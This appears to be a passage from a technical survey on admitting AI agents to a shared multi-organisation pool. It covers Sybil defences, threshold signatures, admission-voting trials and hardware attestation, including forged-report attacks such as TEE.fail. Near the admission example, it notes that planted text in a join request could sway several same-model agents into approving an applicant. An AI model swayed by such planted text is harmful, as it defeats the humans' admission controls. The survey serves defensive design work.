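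Their method gives a minimum number of distinct parties in a group, but it doesn't settle whether any particular pair of identities is distinct. It assumes that message delays reflect distance, that at most a limited number of the measuring machines are dishonest, and that attackers are in few places. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues object to network-position defences in general, arguing that an attacker with more than a handful of positions can fabricate any coordinates. An operator that rents servers in several countries would have enough positions.

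A pool could instead ask for a deposit. *Toward Web 4.0*, a 2026 paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, names staked collateral as one possible basis for telling agents apart, but treats the problem as unsolved. Deposits have an advantage over puzzles because the money stays locked up, so a party can't reuse it for its next identity. However, the first lemma still applies, so a party with a hundred times the minimum deposit can present a hundred identities. Requiring deposits therefore assumes that extra votes are never worth more than the deposits cost. Someone must also hold the money and decide when a member forfeits it.

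### Who knows whom

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) introduced a different approach based on real relationships. It uses a graph in which each edge joins two people who trust each other. An attacker can invent any number of identities and connect them to each other, but each connection to an honest person, called an attack edge, requires winning that person's trust. Even a large group of false identities will therefore be connected to the honest part of the graph by relatively few edges.

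In SybilLimit, the improved version, each member takes many short random walks through the graph and notes the last edge of each. A member accepts a stranger if their lists share an edge. In a simplified calculation in *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, two lists of √m random edges from a graph with m edges overlap with a probability of about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A refined test can bring this close to certainty. A false identity's walk can reach the honest edges only by crossing an attack edge, which seldom happens if there are few attack edges.

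For n honest members, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n·log n false identities per attack edge (a real trust relation between the attacker and an honest member), and SybilLimit accepts on the order of log n. In a simulated network of a million members, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 per attack edge and SybilLimit about 10. To outnumber the honest members, an attacker would need around 500 attack edges against SybilGuard and nearly 100,000 against SybilLimit. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can reduce the number of false identities per attack edge towards zero.

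These bounds assume that attack edges are scarce and that the honest part of the graph is fast mixing, meaning that after about log n steps, a random walk's position hardly depends on where it started. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tested three real networks and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough. But they first removed poorly connected members, and Alvisi and colleagues found that doing so would discard over 85% of the people in a graph of Wikipedia discussions. Real networks also consist of close communities with few links between them, so an honest member of another community can look much like a false identity.

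Attackers on the Chinese social network RenRen used isolated false accounts, each of which befriended many honest users, rather than the crowds of false accounts that these protocols look for. Alvisi and colleagues simulated this attack on a Facebook graph and measured how often each protocol ranked a random honest user above a random false one. SybilLimit scored 0.45 and SybilGuard 0.44, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A crude check had caught over 98% of the false accounts on RenRen by measuring how many of an account's friend requests people accepted and how many of its friends knew each other, though an attacker who knew about the check could evade it.

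This defence seems a poor fit for agents. The edges in Yu's graph represent trust between people who have exchanged a key outside the system, and an agent that exists for one task has no such history. The agents' operators do have relationships, but bounds that hold for a million members guarantee little in a graph of four organisations.

### One credential per person or company

The most direct remedy is to limit how many credentials each party can get. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest giving each person at most one root credential and tying each agent to the person behind it. Other agents could then see when several counterparties belong to the same person. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying each agent to a verified user or company through zkKYC, a way to prove, without revealing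 the documents, that somebody has checked an applicant's identity.

In both schemes, whoever checks the documents takes the authority's place. The pool could accept several checkers to avoid depending on one, but an applicant might then collect a credential from each unless the checkers compare records. With company credentials, one owner can also obtain many by setting up many companies. For agents, Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists.

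A credential system without this limit can meet its security goals and still allow a Sybil attack. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines security as preventing an agent from impersonating another or misreporting its current state.

### When the applicants are AI agents

Schemes that prove personhood rely on a person's body or social ties. *Toward Web 4.0* points out that an agent has neither and that its operator can duplicate it at almost no cost. A credential can therefore be used to count the people or companies behind agents, but it's unclear what it would mean to count the agents themselves.

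In early 2026 the security company Wiz found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop, and the platform couldn't tell an agent from a person running a script. A vote among Moltbook's agents would have revealed little about how many people agreed, even though owning 88 agents isn't an attack.

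ERC-8004, a public register of agents and reviews on three blockchains, provides stronger evidence of manipulation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers its records up to mid-May 2026, when it had 173,473 registrations. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum, partly because some platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them to users. Owners are not allowed to review their own agents, but they can easily open another wallet and review from there. No deposit is required, and the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

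| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no reviews left after removing theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

These flags are inferred from coordinated behaviour and have not been confirmed, and the second row is based on only 76 reviewers. Even so, the number of reviews on this register clearly does not measure the number of independent opinions.

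Giving newcomers less weight offers only limited protection. *Deliberative Curation*, a 2026 protocol for shared knowledge bases, limits the influence of each new identity, but according to its own analysis, an operator can create thousands of them by program. If a newcomer had one hundredth of an established member's weight, 1,000 newcomers would still match ten established members. The proposed additions include limits on the rate of new identities and registration costs for each operator. Removal is also less effective when identities are easy to create, since, as Reid and colleagues observe, an agent that cheats can return under another name.

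Distinct owners don't guarantee distinct judgement either. Suppose ten unrelated companies each send one agent, and all ten agents run the same model. There is no Sybil attack, but the agents may make the same mistakes. If N voters' errors have an average correlation r, they are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

independent voters. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation was 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding agents can never raise this above 1/0.70, or 1.43, and in the experiment the figure stayed almost flat from 5 agents to 40. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2%.

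Comparing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40, which would make ten agents worth about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues trace much of the problem to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers people like. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Their tests used two-choice questions and models of at most 70 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to current agents.

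Buying from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study, compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the correlation may come from questions whose answers were already in the training data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, a 2026 paper on measuring such agreement, cautions that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each model's overall accuracy is 50%, so a calculation using only that figure predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong half the time. They will actually do so 82% of the time, even if neither influences the other and they share no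 flaw beyond finding the same questions hard.

Errors that members share do the same damage to a majority vote whatever their cause. The cause does affect the remedy, since a mix of models can't help with questions that are hard for all of them. It would also be difficult to determine the mix of models in a pool of strangers. Reid and colleagues note that in open environments no operator can observe how many of the other agents rely on the same model.

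## Measured trials of admission by members' vote

The three organisations in the pool know each other, so they can at least tell how many parties are voting. They still need a rule for whose agreement admits a newcomer, and a procedure for giving the newcomer proof of that agreement. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, built such procedures for peer-to-peer software and timed them.

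### Who decides

*Admission control in peer groups* (Kim, Mazzocchi and Tsudik, 2003) sorts admission rules by who makes the decision. The pool's organisations could list in advance every agent that may ever join. They could leave the decision to an outside authority, such as a licensing board, or to the group's founder, such as the hospital. Or the members could decide each case themselves, admitting a newcomer once a minimum number of them, called the threshold, agree.

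A list of approved agents works for a closed group, but it can't include agents that haven't been built yet. Relying on an outside authority, or giving a founder the final say, reintroduces a central party.

A vote threshold can be fixed or proportional. A fixed threshold of three votes is 60% of a pool of five but only 10% of a pool of thirty. A proportional threshold, such as 30% of the members, adjusts to the size of the pool, but somebody has to know that size.

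### From request to certificate

In 2003, Saxena, Tsudik and Yi, in *Admission Control in Peer-to-Peer*, turned the members' vote into a working procedure:

1. The newcomer obtains the group charter, a signed document that gives the group's name, its admission policy, the type of threshold and the signature algorithms.
2. It sends the members a signed join request with its public-key certificate.
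3. Each member checks the signature. A member that approves sends back a signed vote.
4. The newcomer checks the votes and collects at least as many as the threshold requires.
5. A group authority checks the votes and issues a membership certificate. If the group has no such authority, the newcomer assembles the certificate from the votes itself.

The applicant can safely assemble its own certificate because it can't forge the votes. Each vote is also tied to the applicant's identity, so a successful applicant can't hand its votes to somebody else, and two applicants with two votes each can't pool them.

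To prove membership later, the newcomer shows the certificate and signs a fresh challenge with the matching private key.

### Splitting a key among the members

The simplest certificate is a bundle of separately signed votes. A threshold signature replaces the bundle with one signature under one group key. Each member has a share of the private key, and any t members can sign together, but no fewer.

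Adi Shamir's method for splitting a key relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line. Suppose that any two of three members should be able to sign, and that the private key is 7. Pick a random slope, say 3, and work modulo 11:

f(z) = 7 + 3z (mod 11)

Member 1 gets f(1) = 10, member 2 gets f(2) = 2 and member 3 gets f(3) = 5. The key is f(0). Members 1 and 2 could compute it as 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which leaves remainder 7 when divided by 11. Member 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its one point give every possible value of f(0). A threshold of three needs a parabola, and a threshold of t needs a polynomial of degree t − 1.

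The members should never rebuild the key, because whoever did so could sign alone from then on. Schnorr signatures let them sign without rebuilding it. For example, with p = 23 and g = 2, the powers of g modulo p repeat every 11 steps, and the group's public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

1. Member 1 picks a random number, 4, and publishes 2⁴ = 16. Member 2 picks 9 and publishes 2⁹ = 6. The product of the two published values is R = 4.
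2. Both hash R together with the message to get a challenge e. Say e = 3.
3. Member 1 sends 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 9 (mod 11). Member 2 sends 9 − 3 × 1 × 2 = 3.
4. The newcomer adds these partial signatures and gets s = 12 = 1 (mod 11).

The multipliers 2 and −1 are the ones that would be used to rebuild the key. Anyone can check that 2ˢ = R × 13ᵉ modulo 23, and here both sides equal 2. No one can tell from the signature which two members made it.

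A trusted dealer could choose the line, hand out the shares and then delete the line. Distributed key generation needs no dealer, because each member chooses its own line. For example, three members might choose 2 + z, 1 + 5z and 4 + 8z, which add up to 7 + 3z modulo 11. Each member privately sends every other member one point on its line, then adds up the points it holds. The sums are the same shares as before, but nobody has ever known that the key is 7.

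### Four kinds of vote

Saxena and colleagues compared plain RSA signatures, threshold RSA and DSA signatures, and accountable subgroup multisignatures, which combine several members' signatures into one but list who signed. The table gives the steps for a group with no authority. The times are for a threshold of three with 1,024-bit keys on a Pentium III processor of about 1 GHz.

| Scheme | Message steps | Trusted dealer | Shows who voted | Signing | Verifying |
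|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RSA | 2 | No | Yes | 24.2 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Threshold RSA | 4 | Yes | No | 70.4 ms | 24.4 ms |
| Threshold DSA | 6 | Optional | No | 40.9 ms | 5.0 ms |
| Multisignature | 4 | No | Yes | 15.9 ms | 5.3 ms |

With plain signatures, members can vote whenever they are online, and the newcomer collects the votes over time. The other three schemes require the voters to be online at the same time, because each voter's contribution depends on who else is taking part.

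A group has to choose between anonymity and accountability. If the pharmacy's agent later misbehaves, the hospital will probably want to know who voted to admit it, and a threshold signature doesn't show who signed. But anonymous voters are harder to pressure.

### The trials and their verdict

The researchers put all four schemes into Bouncer, a toolkit of about 45,000 lines of C. In *Experimenting with Admission Control in P2P*, Saxena, Tsudik and Yi describe the toolkit and its integration with two existing systems, Gnutella and Secure Spread. Gnutella was a file-sharing network that anyone could join. In Secure Spread, a group messaging system, every member had to acknowledge each change of membership, but nobody checked identities.

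The Secure Spread tests used ten machines at Johns Hopkins University, each running four or five member processes, while the newcomer joined from California. The Gnutella tests used four machines on a fast local network. Each test ran 1,000 times and measured the whole join, from the request to the finished certificate, including network delays.

Joins were fastest with plain RSA in every test. Signing was faster with multisignatures, but plain RSA needed fewer messages and far less time to verify. In larger groups, joins with threshold signatures took about four to seven times as long as with plain RSA. Threshold RSA was unexpectedly slow because multiplying its partial signatures does not give exactly the right result, and correcting it took more than 95% of the verification time.

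Saxena and colleagues concluded that advanced techniques such as verifiable threshold signatures were "not yet ready for prime time". This judgement was mainly about relative resource use, and about battery-powered devices on wireless networks. The absolute times were short. In a related Gnutella test by Narasimha, Tsudik and Yi, in *On the Utility of Distributed Cryptography in P2P and MANETs*, a group of 50 with a threshold of 10 admitted a newcomer in under half a second with every scheme tested. But the figures understate the time the threshold schemes need, because both teams left out a masking step that protects members' shares when they help a newcomer. Narasimha and colleagues also left out the time needed to tell everyone about a changed threshold.

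Plain signatures have a drawback too, because the certificate grows with each vote. In Bouncer, each vote added a 1,024-bit signature and a 952-bit name. Three votes take 5,928 bits (741 bytes), which hardly matters, but twenty-five take 49,400 bits. A threshold DSA signature takes 320 bits however many members vote.

In the Secure Spread version of Bouncer, a newcomer that failed to get enough votes received no refusal and waited forever.

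### Bad shares that nobody could detect

A member can sabotage an admission by sending the newcomer a wrong number, so the newcomer needs a way to check what it receives. In the toy example, whoever chose the line can publish 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8, both modulo 23, which do not reveal the line when the numbers are large. Member 2, whose share is 2, then checks that 2² equals 13 × 8² modulo 23. Both sides equal 4, whereas a wrong share would fail the check.

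Narasimha and colleagues found that this check does not work for the threshold RSA scheme that other researchers had proposed for mobile networks. In their example, the modulus is 119, the base is 3 and the polynomial is 77 + 2z + 5z². Member 7's correct share is 98. The two sides of the check should be equal, but they are 9 and 1, so the correct share fails.

The scheme reduces shares modulo 119, but the powers of 3 modulo 119 repeat every 48 steps. Members could make the check work if they knew the right number to reduce by, but anyone who knows that number can compute the RSA private key. The dealer knows it during setup and then destroys it.

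A dishonest member could therefore send fake shares and fake partial signatures without detection. The newcomer would notice that its certificate was invalid, but it couldn't tell which member's vote was to blame. Later work found a more serious attack, in which as many dishonest members as the scheme was supposed to tolerate could recover the whole private key over time. Threshold DSA has neither problem, because it works modulo a public prime.

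### The authority that stayed

The procedure was meant to work among equals, but Saxena and colleagues kept a group authority to track the number of members. When the threshold is a proportion of the membership, a newcomer needs this number to know how many votes to collect, and in a large network where members come and go, nobody would otherwise know it. Each member therefore regularly sends the authority a signed message to show that it is still there.

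The authority holds none of the group's secrets. If it goes down, the existing members can carry on, but nobody new can join. Changing the threshold was also resource-intensive, so the software did it only when the group had grown or shrunk by more than a set margin.

Six agents that all keep the same member list don't need this count. Bouncer also depended on an outside certificate authority, and that dependence is harder to remove. Bouncer tied each membership certificate to an identity certificate and relied on the authority to give each user only one identity. Without that limit, one party could have voted under many names.

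### Giving newcomers a share

An admitted agent can't take part in later threshold votes until it has a share of the group key. The members can compute one for it without rebuilding the key. In the toy example, a fourth member needs the share f(4) = 8. Members 1 and 2 can compute it from their own shares, 10 and 2, since −2 × 10 + 3 × 2 = −14, which is 8 modulo 11.

The two members agree on masks that cancel, say 5 and −5, and add them to their terms before sending. They send 7 and 1, which still add up to 8. Without the masks, the newcomer could divide each term by its public multiplier and get both shares. The 2003 timings left out this masking step.

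Members can also refresh all the shares without changing the key. They add a random line through zero, say 4z, so the shares of members 1, 2 and 3 change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6. A thief who stole member 1's share before the refresh and member 2's after it would get 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, which is not the key. Narasimha and colleagues point out that this works only if members delete their old shares. They also say that the threshold can be changed in principle, but they considered how to do so without involving every member an open problem.

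### Schnorr on five laptops

Saxena, Tsudik and Yi (2007), in *Threshold cryptography in P2P and MANETs*, abandoned plain signatures and multisignatures because of what they call the lineage problem. An outsider checking the pharmacy's certificate needs the certificates of the three members who signed it, then those of each signer's own three sponsors, and so on back to the founders. With a threshold signature, the outsider needs only the group's public key. The problem matters less inside a small pool, where members already have each other's keys.

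They also ruled out threshold RSA, and compared threshold versions of DSA, Schnorr and BLS (a scheme with short signatures). The tests ran on five laptops in a wireless network, with thresholds from one to nine. Schnorr was the most efficient overall, followed by BLS, then DSA.

With a threshold of three, DSA needs five signers and a group of at least seven, so that two faulty members can't block an admission. Schnorr and BLS need three signers and a group of at least five. The five agents in the pool could therefore use Schnorr or BLS but would need two more members to use DSA. DSA also takes 36 direct messages per admission, compared with 15 for the other two.

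All these tests assumed that enough voters stayed reachable until the protocol finished, so they show how long voting takes but not how often a newcomer fails to find enough voters.

### FROST and newer schemes

In the toy Schnorr protocol above, an attacker who opens many signing sessions at once can combine the members' answers into a signature on a message that nobody approved. FROST, a threshold Schnorr protocol from 2020, prevents this. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), published as RFC 9591, specifies it in full.

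In the first round, each signer i publishes two random values, Dᵢ and Eᵢ, instead of one. In the second round, the signers combine them as

R = product of Dᵢ · Eᵢ^ρᵢ over all signers

where ρᵢ is a hash of the group's public key, the message, everybody's published values and the signer's own number. An answer given for one message and one set of signers is then useless for any other.

A member must never reuse a random number. In the toy protocol, if member 1 used its random number 4 again with a different challenge, anyone could compute its share from the two answers. An operator could accidentally cause this by restoring an agent from a backup or running two copies of it, if both copies use the same stored numbers.

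One version of FROST produces signatures that existing software for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, can verify. A coordinator chooses the signers, passes messages between them and adds up the results, although a group can work without a single coordinator. RFC 9591 does not cover key generation, except in an appendix that uses a trusted dealer, and states that it is not an internet standard.

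Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4*, start from FROST2, a faster variant of FROST in which an attacker can forge a signature without a partial signature from every honest signer it names. Their repaired version makes each signer authenticate the random values it publishes, and their security proof also covers distributed key generation, in which the members generate the keys together. With some of the work done in advance, the repaired version ran 64–79% faster than FROST in tests based on the library of the cryptocurrency Zcash. Wang and colleagues add that NIST's call for contributions on threshold schemes has increased research interest in FROST.

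A large quantum computer could break Schnorr signatures, so other researchers are building threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist such attacks. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reports that one variant signs in 17 milliseconds with a threshold of 2, 94 milliseconds with a threshold of 32, and under three seconds with thresholds up to 128. All the signers ran on one laptop processor, so these times exclude network delays. *LaTSEC* (2026), another quantum-resistant design, identifies the member responsible when signing fails, which threshold RSA could not do in 2003.

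The objection about speed therefore mostly no longer applies, at least on ordinary computers. The signers still have to be online at the same time, and a basic threshold signature hides who voted.

### Voting a member out

Bouncer had no way to remove a member, which its developers expected to be harder than admitting one. *Identity-based Access Control for Ad Hoc Groups* (Saxena, Tsudik and Yi, 2004) proposed a removal procedure. Any member can broadcast a signed request to remove another. Each member records the request on their own revocation list and marks the accused "under review". When the number of requests reaches a threshold at least as high as the one for admission, the accused's status changes to "revoked".

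A removed member still has its share of the group key. In a pool with a threshold of three, three removed members could combine their old shares to sign new membership certificates, so the remaining members must refresh their shares before the third removal. Membership also expires after a set time, so even a member that is never voted out eventually has to apply again.

An outsider can't see the revocation lists, so it has to ask at least three members for a signed answer to find out whether the pharmacy's agent is still a member. The lists can also disagree, because members go offline and miss requests. The procedure doesn't resolve what happens when a group splits in two and each half removes members of the other. The same kind of conflict occurs when groups manage shared keys without a server.

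Saxena and colleagues timed removals on two laptops, but they left out the wait between one member's request and the next. In practice, that wait would probably determine how long a misbehaving agent stays in the pool.

### Three votes for the pharmacy

Suppose the pool's charter sets a fixed threshold of three. The pharmacy's agent sends its signed request to all five members. One of the hospital's agents, one of the insurer's and the laboratory's agent each return a signed vote, and the pharmacy's agent assembles its certificate.

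The threshold counts agents, though, and the hospital and the insurer have two each. Any two of the three organisations can reach three votes together. No organisation can do so alone, but the pharmacy could if the members later admitted two more of its agents.

The certificate proves that three members' keys approved this applicant, but if one of the five members is dishonest, it can supply one of the votes, so only two honest members need to have agreed. For threshold signatures, even the guarantee of two depends on which security level has been proved. On Wang and colleagues' scale, a valid signature at the lowest level guarantees only that at least one honest member took part, while the next level guarantees two. A proof of the lowest level implies the next one, but with a weaker bound on the attacker's chance of success, by a factor of ten for five members and a threshold of three.

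The certificate also omits the voters' reasons. The procedure begins when a member approves a request and does not specify what the member should check first. The hospital's agent might have reviewed the pharmacy's licence and test records, or it might approve every request that arrives in the right format. Bouncer suggests basing votes on a model of trust but leaves this for future work.

Threshold schemes assume that an attacker controls fewer members than the threshold. This is plausible if the attacker has to break into each machine separately, but less so if several agents run the same model and read the same join request, because one piece of planted text might persuade three of them at once. All three would then cast valid votes, and the pharmacy's agent would get the same certificate it would have received after a careful examination.

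## Tests of hardware attestation: proving what an agent runs

Before the hospital's agent votes on the newcomer, it could ask for evidence of the software the pharmacy is running. Remote attestation is meant to provide this evidence. Hardware in the pharmacy's machine signs a report of which software the machine has loaded, and the hospital checks the report. A valid certificate isn't enough because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, the agent that holds it may be running a compromised model.

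### From a measurement to a decision

RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, names the roles. The pharmacy's machine is the attester, and the hospital's agent is the relying party. A verifier judges the evidence. The chip's manufacturer usually acts as endorser, vouching that the chip measures software and signs reports properly. A reference value provider supplies the hashes of approved software. A typical check runs as follows:

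1. When the machine starts, code fixed in the hardware computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the agent. Each hash is a measurement.
2. The hospital's agent sends a fresh nonce.
3. A protected part of the machine signs the measurements and the nonce with an attestation key that the agent's own software can't reach.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's endorsement, checks the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
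5. The hospital's agent receives the verifier's result and applies the hospital's own policy to it.

A program can't falsify its own hash, because an earlier program has already recorded it. But the chain of measurements covers the model's weights only if the software that loads them also measures them. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the measurements may date from when the machine started.

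The pharmacy could have one verifier check its evidence and show the result to all five members, like a passport. Or each member could send the evidence to a verifier of its choice, like an employer running a background check. A single verifier would be another central party. Members can avoid that by running their own verifiers, but each then needs reference values for the pharmacy's software. If the pharmacy keeps its code and prompt secret, the hospital can learn from a matching hash only that they haven't changed since the last check.

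When two agents attest to each other, one must show its evidence before it has checked the other. That evidence might reveal outdated firmware that an attacker could exploit. The SIGMA key-exchange protocol has the same problem with identities, because one party must reveal its identity before it has verified the other's.

### Tying the report to the connection

In a relay attack, an attacker's ordinary computer accepts the hospital's connection, forwards the nonce to a genuine protected machine and returns that machine's report. The report is valid, but the hospital is sending patient records to the attacker. This resembles Lowe's attack on the 1978 protocol.

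One remedy is for the protected machine to generate a TLS key pair and include the public key in the signed report. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how this can fail in Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI computing. The signed report covers the key but not the connection, so an attacker who extracts the private key can relay the session. Extraction requires physical access or a side-channel attack. There was no patch when the entry appeared in March 2026.

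Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, tie the report to the Diffie–Hellman value that the server creates for each connection. If that value is Y = gʸ, the report includes

b = H(server label, group, Y)

where H is a hash function and "group" identifies the arithmetic in use. The client computes b from the handshake it received and holds back its data until a matching report arrives. An attacker with the server's stolen certificate key could sign a different Y but couldn't get a report for it. If the attacker forwards the real Y, it doesn't know y and can't read the traffic. The proof assumes that y never leaves the protected machine.

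The client and server can also attest to each other. In that case the client's value has its own label, so neither side's report can be used as the other's. In tests with one-way attestation, 1 kB requests took 57–66% less time than with a design that wraps one encrypted connection inside another.

The attestation report has to accompany the certificate rather than replace it. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed Intel's RA-TLS and a draft standard, which both send the report instead of the certificate. They found that an attacker could divert the client to a different server, because approved software on genuine hardware could be running on anybody's machine.

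Researchers disagree about when to attest. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting during the TLS handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven ways of tying an attestation report to the handshake were insecure when tested with an automated prover. An earlier draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. Sardar and colleagues object to the newer draft because its binding contains no secret shared by both ends. Gu and colleagues' binding doesn't contain one either, so its safety depends on keeping y secret.

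The alternative is to attest after the handshake, using a value derived from the finished connection's secrets. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) reports no known attack on this approach, but a formal proof is still in progress. According to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, the working group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases by September 2026.

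### Agents that attest to each other

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), measures the agent's code, models and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) as well as the operating system. After a run, it also measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and signs everything together with the user's nonce. To save time, it skips components it has already measured. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes how Omega's agents include a fingerprint of their full software configuration in messages, so that agents can check their peers before admitting them to shared work.

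Agents from different organisations will often run on chips from different makers. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which lets protected environments on Intel and AMD hardware attest to each other through records on a blockchain. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also includes mutual attestation in its design but reports no measurements.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) presents a simulation that compares hashes and blocks an agent from running if its model, pinned tools or system prompt differ from the approved versions. Comparing hashes this way isn't enough for remote attestation, because the checks run in the same process as the agent and produce no signed report. The simulation also doesn't repeat the checks when a request reaches an agent in another organisation. A pool of strangers would need both the signed report and the repeated checks.

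### The cost of protected hardware

Attestation is most useful when the software runs in a trusted execution environment, where hardware keeps the machine's owner from reading or altering memory. This used to be impractical for large models, but recent measurements suggest that it no longer is, although the overhead varies widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) covers ordinary processors as well as Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

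| Hardware | Model | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | under 10% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

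Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, protected speed, while the table divides by the unprotected speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a loss of only 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200.

Software settings can matter more than the chip. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured losses of 30–40% with standard software on the same B200s. Encrypting the link to the GPU doesn't slow its calculations, but it raises the time needed to send an instruction from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the software recorded the whole step and sent it as one instruction, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

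Users may notice the added delay more than the lost throughput. On the H100, protection increased the wait for the first word or word fragment by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 without protection.

These tests measured speed, not security. Wang and colleagues switched off Secure Boot, which checks software signatures at startup, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation or the time to start a protected machine. For an agent that exists for one short task, delays from attestation and startup could matter more than losing a few per cent of throughput.

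### Forged reports

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use physical access to a machine to extract secrets from protected environments on Intel or AMD processors. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that they obtained secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines in trusted status. The keys also let them undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, so an AI workload could appear protected while running without protection.

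Anyone with such a key can sign a report about software that isn't running. The undated post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, describes a forged TEE.fail report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. The equipment cost about $1,000. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on protected hardware, and received the secret seed its members share. They recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes and require further permission. Under that recommendation, the pool would keep voting on newcomers even if every applicant can attest.

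Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to the Ritual post. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) explains that a fix would require changing the memory encryption hardware, and considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for one.

Sakurai instead proposes that an organisation vouch for the chips in its own guarded buildings. The organisation signs each chip's unique identifier, and a verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches a signed one. An attacker can no longer pass with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different chip. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. The organisation can also withdraw its signature without waiting for the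 manufacturer.

This works only if the organisation is trustworthy. If the pharmacy keeps its server in its own basement, it has the physical access to attack the machine and the authority to vouch for it. The hospital would probably want a cloud provider that it trusts to house the server and sign for it. That brings back a third party, although different members could accept different providers.

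### The manufacturer as trusted party

Even with secure buildings, every report depends on the chip's manufacturer, which endorses the attestation keys and which verifiers rely on to identify genuine chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake protected machine. The fake could then join a network, possibly undetected.

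An honest manufacturer's mistakes can also undermine attestation. The same survey describes ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let attackers forge attestations using software alone. A pool that accepts hardware from several manufacturers doesn't depend on a single one, but it gives attackers more chances to get in, because forging a report from any accepted manufacturer's hardware would be enough.

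Attestation also does not solve the Sybil problem. A chip's identifier could show that two agents share a machine, but the pharmacy can buy or rent as many machines as it can afford.

### Which model is behind the interface?

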